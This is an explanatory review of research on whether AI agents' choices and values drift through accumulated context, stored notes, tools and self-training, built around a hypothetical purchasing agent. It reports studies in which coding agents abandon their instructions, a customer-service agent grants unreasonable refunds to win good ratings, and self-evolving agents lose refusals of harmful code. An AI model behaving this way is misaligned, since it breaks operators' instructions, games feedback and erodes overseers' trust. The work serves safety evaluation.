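In the largest comparison, Ding and colleagues gave 23 models the same Claude Code session of 9,643 steps, testing 22 of them at 12 points and Kimi K2.6 at one. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 models. Among the models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. On factual questions such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested.

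The gap often appeared early, as a closer look at four Claude models shows:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

At step 1, the history contains a single message, so a long record of past outputs can't explain Sonnet 4.5's gap. Across the 57 sessions, which Ding and colleagues tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap declined slightly from the first third to the last, although a self-reinforcing effect should have grown over thousands of steps.

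Compaction changed the gap little, by an average of −0.03 over 169 compactions, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.019. So a company shouldn't expect routine compaction to undo a shift in behaviour.

Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner. The exchange reminds the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences and demonstrates a one-line answer. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Three placebo exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so some of the gain came from inserting any orderly exchange. Stating the instructions twice, without a demonstration, worked as well as the original exchange (2.99). Much of what the judge rewards is not claiming preferences, which the reminder calls for, so a high score may show only that the model followed the reminder.

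The measured drift also depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165 according to the main judge, but five judges gave averages from −0.116 to 0.166. Measures without a judge provide firmer evidence that real sessions affect behaviour. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. The gap varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

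ContextEcho doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's own outputs. Its main comparison is like comparing the purchasing agent's 60% with a full history to its 15% with filler. That 45-point difference combines the 35 points from the agent's outputs with the 10 from everything else. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the answers about as much as the original session did, so the effect seems to come from real working sessions in general rather than from one particular history.

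Claude wrote the agent's side of the session used to compare 23 models, so most of them were also reading another model's transcript. Ding and colleagues say that drift from a model's own history remains untested for all 23. They could test this by letting each model complete a session, then branching from that session and replacing only the model's replies.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters from a list of 275 and recorded their average activations. For each model, they subtracted the average across characters from the average for its usual assistant behaviour. This gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could measure how close the model is to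 its usual behaviour at a given moment.

Lu and colleagues then followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users were emotionally distressed or asked about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how much that position changed from the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. Since the model's earlier replies also influence what users write next, a stricter test would rewrite those replies and keep the user's messages the same.

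The axis also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues limited how far activations in two of the models could move from the assistant end, harmful responses to prompts that assign a harmful character fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss of ability on four standard tests. But Ding and colleagues found that pushing Qwen3-32B back along the same axis after a coding session did not restore its usual answers. They tried this at only one layer, so another intervention might work. Even so, returning an internal measure to normal doesn't guarantee that behaviour will follow.

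For the purchasing agent, a researcher might look for a direction in the agent's activations that separates thrifty choices from cautious ones. With fixed weights, activations and outputs both depend on the context, so an empty history would necessarily reset both. Measuring activations would be more useful in the version with rewritten choices. If cheap orders fell to 25% but the activations stayed at the thrifty end of that direction, the agent might still favour low cost in other tasks.

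## When does a measured shift show changed preferences?

Even if the company measures the shift at identical prices, with enough runs to rule out chance, it has only measured a change in choices. A choice depends on what the agent wants, what it believes about the options and how it turns the two into a decision. A change in any of these could raise the purchasing agent's share of cheap orders from 10% to 60%.

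### Many rewards fit the same choices

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers observe an agent's behaviour and try to infer its reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it. An agent's *policy* is what it does in every situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One of them assigns zero to every outcome, which makes every policy optimal.

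Suppose the purchasing agent always picks the option it values most, and it buys certified valves even though uncertified ones cost $20 less. It would make the same choice whether it valued the certificate at $21 or $2,000. A drop in that value from $21 to $19 would change every order, while a drop from $2,000 to $30 would change none. So the size of a shift in choices is a poor guide to the size of any change in preferences.

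The problem is worse if the agent might not choose optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function fits $\pi$ when paired with some planner, such as one that returns $\pi$ for any reward function.

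For example, suppose the agent always bought certified valves on day 1 and always buys cheap ones on day 60. All of these accounts fit:

| Account | Reward on day 1 | Reward on day 60 | Rule on day 1 | Rule on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New preference | Certified 1, cheap 0 | Certified 0, cheap 1 | Pick the highest reward | Pick the highest reward |
| Copying | Certified 1, cheap 0 | Certified 1, cheap 0 | Pick the highest reward | Repeat the most common past choice |
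| Perversity | Certified 1, cheap 0 | Certified 1, cheap 0 | Pick the highest reward | Pick the lowest reward |
| No preferences | Both 0 | Both 0 | Always certified | Always cheap |

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out accounts that seem contrived, such as perversity. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so an agent that always works against its own goals fits the choices as well as one that sensibly pursues the opposite goals, and its description is barely longer. An agent with no goals and a fixed set of responses is among the simplest accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any realistic account of a person would be more complex than these, because it has to specify the person's many biases. Their measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner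 and reward, depends on the programming language.

Solving the problem requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. Observing the agent in more situations wouldn't be enough, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who acts normally in some situations but whose behaviour someone else overrides in others, for instance by manipulation. The person might be rational throughout but want different things in the two situations, or they might want the same thing throughout but their overridden behaviour doesn't serve it. If sixty days of past orders replace the manipulator, the first account is changed values and the second is self-conditioning that leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann favour the second account for people because they consider it very unlikely that someone's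 true preferences match whatever a manipulator imposed. That plausibility judgement is less compelling for the purchasing agent, whose record may contain good reasons to buy cheap parts.

Looking inside the agent can help. In another of their examples, a poker player called Alice matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Alice's program would show which explanation is right if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A researcher who finds a "thrifty" direction in the purchasing agent's activations likewise has to show that it represents thriftiness.

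### Patience and beliefs

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, studied decisions in which today's choice affects tomorrow's options. They proved that choice data determine an agent's utilities only after the analyst fixes three things: the discount factor $\beta$, which is how much a gain one step later counts compared with a gain now; the distribution of the random influences on choice; and the utility of one reference option, both now and later. Different assumptions lead to different utilities that fit the data equally well.

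Suppose the cheap supplier starts a loyalty scheme on day 30, so that each cheap order brings better terms later. With a common choice of distribution, the probability $p$ of a cheap order satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta u + \beta F,$$

where $\Delta u$ is the immediate advantage of buying cheap and $F$ is the later gain. The left side rises by 2.6 when $p$ goes from 10% to 60%. If the scheme raises $F$ from 0 to 2.9, an analyst who assumes that the agent ignores the future ($\beta = 0$) will conclude that $\Delta u$ has risen by 2.6. One who assumes $\beta = 0.9$ will conclude that it has hardly changed, since $0.9 \times 2.9 \approx 2.6$.

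Magnac and Thesmar show that the analyst can estimate $\beta$ by comparing two situations in which an option has the same current value but a different expected future value. For instance, some of today's cheap orders could come with a voucher for the next cheap order. The voucher doesn't make today's part better, so it should affect today's choice only if the agent looks ahead. With a language model, the company would have to check that the word "voucher" doesn't by itself make the model more likely to place the order.

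They also assume that the agent's beliefs about what will happen next are correct, which is risky in a before-and-after comparison. In the earlier example, the agent always counted a failed part as a $1,000 loss. It switched to cheap parts, which save $20, because it had lowered its estimate of their extra failure rate from 3 percentage points to 1. If the true figure was 2 points throughout, an analyst who assumes the agent knew this will mistake the change of belief for a change of preference, inferring that the agent counted a failure as a loss of more than $1,000 on day 1 and less than $1,000 on day 60.

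### What varied environments add

Varying an agent's circumstances can considerably narrow the range of rewards that could explain its choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied entropy-regularised agents, which choose better options more often but not always. If an analyst sees such an agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the agent's choices determine the reward up to a constant.

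For example, suppose each cheap order earns a loyalty point that expires after the next order. One agent values a cheap part at 0.9 and doesn't care about points. Another doesn't care about the part, but assigns a value of 1 to having a point when it places its next order. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cheap order is worth 0.9 to both agents, and they behave identically. With a discount factor of 0.5, a cheap order is still worth 0.9 to the first agent but only 0.5 to the second. If the supplier stops giving points, a cheap order is worth nothing to the second agent.

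A second environment doesn't always help. If deliveries take longer but every cheap order still earns a point, the two agents remain indistinguishable. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why. Analysts can add certain bonuses to a reward function, with later deductions that cancel them out, without affecting an agent's choices. If such adjustments can make two reward functions identical in both environments, analysts can't use the agent's choices to tell them apart.

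Cao and colleagues' result requires the reward to be the same in both environments. The company therefore can't use day 1 as one environment and day 60 as the other, because that would assume the agent's preferences haven't changed. It has to vary the conditions for copies of the day-1 agent, do the same for copies of the day-60 agent, and compare the two sets of results. It also has to assume something about how the agent chooses.

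### Practical tests

A simple version is to offer the same trade-off at several prices. Let $S$ be the saving from buying cheap, $W$ the most that the agent would pay for a certificate, and $\tau$ a measure of how random its choices are:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{S-W}{\tau}.$$

With $\tau = \$10$ and a saving of $20, a fall in $W$ from $42 to $16 would raise the rate of cheap orders from 10% to 60%. An agent that blindly copied a record with 60% cheap orders would also reach 60%. Testing other savings would distinguish the two, because only the copying agent would stay at 60% whatever the saving.

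| Saving | Day 1 | Day 60, if certificates are worth less to the agent | Day 60, if it blindly copies its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | 17% | 60% |
| $20 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| $40 | 45% | 92% | 60% |

Greater randomness alone can't explain the shift, because a larger $\tau$ moves the 10% rate towards 50% but never past it. The influence of a record is harder to detect if it makes the agent favour cheap orders but still respond to prices. If the record adds 2.6 to the left side of the equation, as past orders do in the habit model, it has the same effect as a $26 fall in $W$ at every price. A fall in $W$ could also reflect a new belief about how often cheap parts fail. The company needs further tests to distinguish these explanations.

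| Test | Certificates matter less to the agent | It believes cheap parts are safer | It follows its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the saving | Switches to cheap at a lower saving | Switches to cheap at a lower saving | Responds less, or appears to switch at a lower saving |
| State the failure rates convincingly | Shift remains | Shift disappears | Shift mostly remains |
| Give it an unrelated trade-off | Leans towards the cheap option | No lean, unless it now distrusts certificates in general | No lean, unless the task resembles ordering |
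| Reword the order | Shift remains | Shift remains | Shift may shrink if the order looks less like past ones |
| Ask what it values | Gives safety less weight | Gives safety the same weight, but calls the parts reliable | Its answer may not match its orders |
| Remove past choices, keep other evidence | Shift remains if something else sustains it | Shift remains if the evidence is still there | Shift disappears |

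No single row is decisive. The restart and the last test show what sustains the shift, but not whether it was a change in values.

The company should also check that its tests can detect a real change. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to have preset attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets. The company could do a similar check by running its tests on a copy of the purchasing agent with a deliberately altered preference.

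Rewording a question tests consistency only if the facts and the stakes stay the same. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then gave them specific choices. Across 23 principles, the probability of following a given principle differed between the two by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But in one pair of scenarios, a car swerves to save five people and hits one person in the first and two in the second, so anyone who weighs lives might change their answer. Gu and colleagues also warn against asking for the principle and the choice in the same chat, because the model may adjust its choice to match what it has just said.

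### Do language models have stable preferences to begin with?

If a model's preferences vary widely even without a long history, a difference between day 1 and day 60 is weak evidence that anything lasting has changed. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models have coherent values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models were more consistent, and the results held up when the researchers translated or rephrased the questions or put unrelated text before them.

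Buchanan and Foster reached a more mixed conclusion in July 2026. They had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, answering with a single token. The probability that a model samples a token rises exponentially with the token's internal score, the same formula economists use for choices with random influences. The scores can therefore serve as utilities, and Buchanan and Foster read them directly for models with public weights. All twelve models were risk averse, to differing degrees. They ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect. But moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two.

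These effects rarely reverse a strong preference, but they matter when a model is close to indifferent. If moving the cheap supplier to the top of the list adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing it, a 99% rate barely changes, but a 60% rate rises to 71%. The day-60 purchasing agent is much more sensitive to such details than an agent that nearly always makes the same choice. The single-token format also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, as a purchasing agent might before placing an order.

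*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested a larger change than rephrasing. It placed the same choices in different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected over 1.2 million decisions from five models. In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits. The study compared every pair of tasks for each model and trait, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama-3.1-8B the least.

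In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. This agrees with Buchanan and Foster's finding that the order of preferences is steadier than their strength. The purchasing agent's choice depends on one such rate, the number of dollars it would pay for a certificate. In the price example, dividing $42 by 2.47 gives $17, which would raise the share of cheap orders from 10% to 57%. The experiment's outcomes were very different from valves, so the factor may not carry over, but the calculation shows that a fairly small change in the exchange rate can change many of the agent's orders.

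These results don't prove that the models' basic preferences vary. A model that writes a Reddit post may choose what suits Reddit, as a human copywriter would, while its aim of doing the task well stays the same. Some of the shifts can't reflect preferences, because they occurred on largely factual questions. Choices differed significantly in 31% of cases for two such traits, life expectancy and democracy, compared with 40% for subjective ones such as having "better vibes". The company should also ask the day-60 agent some questions with known answers. If those answers shift too, the cause probably affects more than the agent's values.

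### What agents say and what they do

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models' positions before and after the models debated, faced persuasion, read long texts or did research. They recorded stated positions separately from actions, such as whether a model ordered plastic cutlery after supporting a ban on it. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

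| Model and activity | Stated position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7 | 9.9 |

In debate, GPT-5's statements shifted more than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4's statements shifted less than its actions. Under persuasion, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, and actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A company that relied on interviewing its agent could therefore miss a change in what the agent orders, or find a change of opinion that has little effect on those orders. The smallest gaps between statements and actions are harder to interpret, because actions may vary more than statements from one run to the next.

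The high rates for debate and persuasion may come partly from the choice of questions. The safety questions were ones on which two models initially disagreed, and answers to such questions may be easier to shift than most. The reading and research tests used political questions instead, so the difference between the 54.7% rate for debate and GPT-5's 13.5% rate of stated change after reading doesn't show that debate is four times as powerful.

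Geng and colleagues also masked the sentences most closely related to each political question to find out which part of a text was responsible. In most cases the shifts remained, which suggests that the general slant of a text matters as well as its specific arguments, though this test covered only two models and ten questions. Similarly, a record full of remarks about thrift might affect how the purchasing agent chooses translators, even if none of the remarks mentions translation.

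Geng and colleagues use "beliefs" to include positions such as support for gun control, which combine factual beliefs with preferences. A model that changes its position may have accepted new evidence, adopted a new priority or inferred what the user wants to hear. The researchers measured the changes immediately afterwards, so it is also unclear how long the changes last.

### Why do coding agents drift more in one direction?

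In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the values that agents bring to a task. In each run, an agent completed twelve programming tasks in random order under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. The researchers then swapped the values that the instruction and the comments favoured. They tested three pairs of values with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, running each condition ten times.

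GPT-5 mini drifted most clearly. When its instructions favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, it went from never violating the instruction to violating it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely drifted when the two values were swapped. Both GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned instructions to keep personal data identifiable when comments favoured privacy, but almost never did so without the comments. Grok showed the opposite pattern on this pair, following comments against anonymising data.

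Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to values that the models already held. Such values could explain both the asymmetry and the rise over time without changing. For example, suppose the log-odds of a violation are the sum of −6 for the instruction, +2 if the violation favours security or −2 if it favours efficiency, and a pressure from the comments that grows from 1 to 6 as they accumulate. Violations in favour of security then rise from 5% to 88%, and those in favour of efficiency from 0.1% to 12%, although the agent's leaning towards security stays the same throughout.

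The asymmetry is not conclusive evidence of prior values either, because the comments on one side may have been more persuasive. One comment favouring privacy cites external auditors, legal penalties and an order that takes effect immediately. A comment favouring usefulness says that a model lost accuracy without demographic data. An agent that wanted only to do what its employer wished might give more weight to an apparent legal order. To test this, the evaluator could attribute both sets of comments to the same manager and make them equally urgent.

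Some violations may reflect neither prior nor changed values. In one condition, agents had instructions to write passwords directly into the code, and the scoring software counted a violation whenever none of the listed passwords appeared. An agent that forgot the instruction would therefore seem to favour security. GPT-5 mini and Grok violated this instruction more often over time even without opposing comments, but a second model that checked for deliberate violations didn't confirm this pattern.

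Evidence of changed values would require a different comparison. After the twelfth task, the evaluator could remove the comments, replace the agent's code with code that followed the instruction, and offer an unrelated trade-off between security and convenience with no instruction about which to prefer. If the agent favoured security more than an identical copy asked before the first task, something in the remaining history would have shifted its preferences or its beliefs about security. If both favoured security equally, the comments or the agent's earlier code might still have caused a temporary change, so the evaluator should offer the trade-off again with each of them left in place.

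## What if the agent keeps memories or has its weights updated?

If the purchasing agent has fixed weights and no stored notes, a restart always returns it to its day-1 behaviour. But many agents keep some state after a restart. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, divides an agent's state into four parts: the weights, the memory (including the current context), the tools and skills it can use, and the workflow, or how several agents split up a job. An agent's output can change any of these, and the change can affect later tasks even after the output has left the context.

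### How an output outlasts its context

Suppose the agent writes a note on day 20 saying "uncertified valves are fine for most machines", and its software adds this note to every new session. Clearing the order history doesn't remove the note. The agent might also edit its self-description, a file that tells the model what kind of agent it is, from "careful buyer" to "thrifty buyer". The note works like evidence, while the self-description works more like an instruction. Finally, the company might train the model on the agent's order logs. Past orders then affect the weights, so they can influence later orders even if all the saved text is deleted.

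An agent's memory can be a biased sample of its past actions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents that save interactions with good feedback and retrieve similar ones for new tasks. If the purchasing agent gets good feedback for saving money, and cheap parts fail only months later, its memory will fill with cheap orders that looked successful.

The point at which self-conditioning becomes a cause of changed values depends on the definition:

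| Where past outputs survive | Altered weights | Fresh context | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order history only | Never | Never | Once the history affects unrelated choices |
| Stored note or rewritten self-description | Never | Once the first order of a new session differs, if the restart keeps the file | Once the file affects unrelated choices |
| Training data | Once training alters the weights | Once the new weights alter the first order | Once the new weights affect unrelated choices |

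The fresh-context definition now depends on whether a restart clears the agent's files. The company should clear them when deciding whether to retrain the model. If every session loads the files, it should keep them when predicting how the agent will behave tomorrow.

An out-of-date note can also change an agent's behaviour. If the agent recorded a shortage of certified valves on day 20, it might still be avoiding them on day 60. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, found that models make this kind of mistake even when the current facts are in the context. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions for which it had all the evidence. Judges from two model families attributed 16 of the failures to stale or incomplete information, though human annotators chose that explanation less often. The company can test for this by correcting the note.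 If the agent goes back to using certified valves, its values probably hadn't changed.

### Restoring the self-description but keeping the memory

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description also restores its old behaviour. The original description told GPT-4.1 mini to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. An edited version told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. While the edited version was active, the agent received repeated requests from a user whose team valued speed over completeness, and decided whether to store each exchange.

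The agent then gave advice on five tasks, such as whether to approve a contract with a vague clause. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7 for how strongly it showed the edited style.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edit plus memory | Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Kept | 5.4 |

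Tallam measures how much of the shift remained with the ratio

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68.$$

Restoring the original self-description left about two-thirds of the shift in place. A company that restores only the file it can easily read may therefore fail to reverse much of the change in behaviour.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent's own outputs or the edited description left a lasting trace. The memory contained a user's requests for speed, including one that asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more. An agent that still wanted to serve its user as much as before would comply. Tallam would have needed another condition in which the agent received the same requests but kept its original self-description throughout. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the edit would have left no trace.

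The test also covered only one model family and five tasks. The judge saw the active self-description next to each answer, which may have influenced its scores. The edit alone reached the top of the scale, so any strengthening of the effect by memory would not have appeared in the scores.

Tallam then ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and no judge. The memory was 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had written, all unrelated to the tasks. Tallam used a separate model to represent the meaning of each answer, then measured its distance from the meaning of the control answer. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance was 0.153 with only the edited description and 0.149 with the original description and the memory. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 0.130 and 0.145.

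Tallam concedes that these results could mean either that the memory carried the edited behaviour forward or that any change to the context shifts a model's answers by about this much. A planned follow-up includes a condition with meaningless filler of the same length as the memory, which should help to separate these explanations. Another condition restores the description and clears the memory, but Tallam points out that this gives the model exactly the same input as the control.

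### Notes from overworked agents

Another experiment from 2026, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested whether working conditions affect the political attitudes agents express. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C" on a team of four and summarised a technical document. In half the sessions, a manager quickly accepted the work and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate summaries for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manner and whether workers who performed poorly faced replacement.

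In a survey afterwards, models that had done the repetitive work questioned the system's legitimacy more. The shift was only about 2–5% on a seven-point scale, though for Sonnet it reached 0.6 standard deviations. Pay and how the manager treated them made no large difference.

These sessions don't isolate the effect of the agents' own outputs, because the repetitive ones were longer and contained the manager's rejections as well as the agents' extra drafts. A smaller follow-up comes closer to isolating it. Agents wrote notes of two or three paragraphs for future instances of themselves, and new agents received these notes before doing the easy version of the job. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. On average, agents who received notes from the repetitive sessions still showed the shift in attitudes, even though their own work was easy.

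An output had therefore affected later sessions after its original context was gone. It is less clear that authorship mattered, because a manager's report of the same conditions might have had the same effect. The weights hadn't changed, so deleting the notes would have removed the effect.

The researchers put "preferences" in quotation marks when they ask whether agents' preferences drift. They think a model may be taking on a persona that fits its context, such as a frustrated worker, rather than revealing ingrained motives. Some of the models' writing also showed awareness of being in a study. The survey measured what the models said, so it doesn't show whether they would work less carefully or treat anyone differently.

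### Memory, tools and weights in self-improving agents

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested different ways agents improve themselves and found that each could make them less safe.

In one test of memory, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B repaired software for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had learned. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The strategies came from ordinary repairs, so their effect carried over to a different kind of request. The drop might still reflect a stronger focus on completing code rather than a new attitude to harm. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised refusals only to 66.9%.

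Changes through memory can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60, its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a different pattern, in which safety fell sharply at the start and no model recovered. With measurements from only day 1 and day 60, the purchasing company couldn't tell which pattern its agent had followed.

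Shao and colleagues had agents write a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a similar task with a hidden security risk. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some failures came from flaws in the stored tool, and others from careless use of a sound one. A flawed tool can keep causing harm even if the agent's preferences haven't changed. For example, a script that sorts suppliers by price and drops the certification column could lead an agent to order from cheap suppliers more often.

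To study weight updates, the researchers used models that set themselves coding problems and learn by solving them. The models gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. But comparing a model before and after training can't show whether the decline depended on training on its own outputs, since coding problems from another source might have had the same effect.

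*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise similar agents that couldn't. All the agents had fixed weights. On the final tests, the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety checks and the others failed none. This gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers had searched for tasks that only the self-modifying agents failed. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks tried during the search, the failure rates were 32% for the self-modifying agents and 24% for the others. This comparison is fairer, although the search had shaped these tasks too. Das and colleagues also note that they can attribute failures only to self-modification as a whole. Attributing them to a particular note or tool would require a comparison with an agent that differs only in that note or tool.

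### Training on the agent's own text

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, provide the control that the self-training comparison lacks. They trained two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five generations on text from the previous generation, and trained matching control models for the same amount on real text. At the end, the self-trained models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Since the amount of training was equal, the difference must come from the text.

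Text alone can carry that drift from one generation to the next, without changes building up in the weights. *Break Step* (2026) also trained models repeatedly on their own text, and for one of them the result was about the same whether each generation started from the original weights or from the previous generation's. Three of the eight models tested lost coherence within three generations. Neither study measured values, and a purchasing agent that can no longer write a sensible order has a different problem from one whose values have changed.

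Two other studies are closer to values. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on statements about what they are. This changed their stated preferences about modification and replication, even when the statements contained no preferences or goals. All the choices were hypothetical, with one question per conversation. Still, training an agent on its own description of itself could affect choices that the description never mentions. *Value Drifts* (2025) suggests that the type of training matters. Training on example answers set models' stances on topics such as abortion, and later training on comparisons between better and worse answers barely moved them. This result comes from two popular datasets, and order logs full of cheap choices might have a larger effect.

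### Crossing weights with history

Suppose that on day 30 the company trained the purchasing agent's model on the agent's order logs. By day 60, both the weights and the history have changed. To separate their effects, the company can run the old and new weights, each with an empty history and the full history, keeping instructions and prices the same. The rates below are invented.

| | Empty history | Full history | Effect of history |
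|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 10% | 45% | +35 points |
| New weights | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Effect of new weights | +20 points | +15 points | |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the new weights:

$$(60-45)-(30-10)=-5 \text{ points}.$$

The new weights alone raise the rate by 20 points and the history alone raises it by 35. Together they raise it by 50, which is 5 less than the sum, possibly because training has already taught the model some of what the history shows. Averaging the two estimates of each effect, as before, gives 17.5 points for the weights and 32.5 for the history.

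The size of the interaction depends on whether the company measures it in percentage points or log-odds. If the effects added up in log-odds, as in the habit model, the new weights with the full history would give 76% instead of 60%. The company should therefore choose a scale before it sees the results. Small interactions also take many runs to detect. About 60 runs of each version would be enough to detect the 20-point effect of the weights with an empty history, but the 5-point interaction would need about 2,500 runs of each of the four versions.

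The 30% rate with an empty history counts as changed values under the fresh-context definition. The company still has to give the retrained model an unrelated task to test whether the change carries over to other tasks. Buchanan and Foster tested their retrained models on investment choices left out of training, which rules out simple memorisation but not a change limited to investments.

The table also doesn't show which part of the training caused the 20-point rise. To find out, the company could train another copy for just as long on the same logs, but with the choices rewritten so that only 10% are cheap. If this copy orders cheap parts 12% of the time with an empty history, the choices in the logs account for 18 of the 20 points, and the rest of the training accounts for 2.

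After day 30, the new weights also affected the history. Any additional cheap orders the agent placed because of them became part of the record, so running both sets of weights with the same record leaves out this indirect effect. To include it, the company would have to start separate copies on day 30, some with the old weights and some with the new, and let each build its own history.

*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) carried out part of this design by comparing a model given another model's history from earlier sessions with the same model starting from scratch. When Qwen3.5-27B inherited the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, two of its measured habits, verification and the use of budget terms, fell nearly to the smaller model's levels. The shifts were weaker in web search, where long documents may have crowded out the earlier model's reasoning.

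### Adding and swapping memories

If the agent also keeps notes, there are eight combinations to test. These rates are invented too:

| Weights | History | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Empty | 10% | 25% |
| Old | Full | 45% | 45% |
| New | Empty | 30% | 40% |
| New | Full | 60% | 60% |

In this example, the notes repeat what the full history already contains, so deleting them from the running agent changes nothing. But if the company clears the history and leaves the notes, the new weights give 40% instead of 30%. The company could miss this effect if it only tests deleting the notes while the history is still in place.

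Another approach is to swap memories between agents. Suppose two copies have the same weights and instructions, but one orders cheap parts 60% of the time and the other 10%. The company can restart both with empty histories and give each the other's notes. If the high rate follows the notes, the notes sustain the difference. An agent that kept its old history might notice that its new notes describe orders it never placed.

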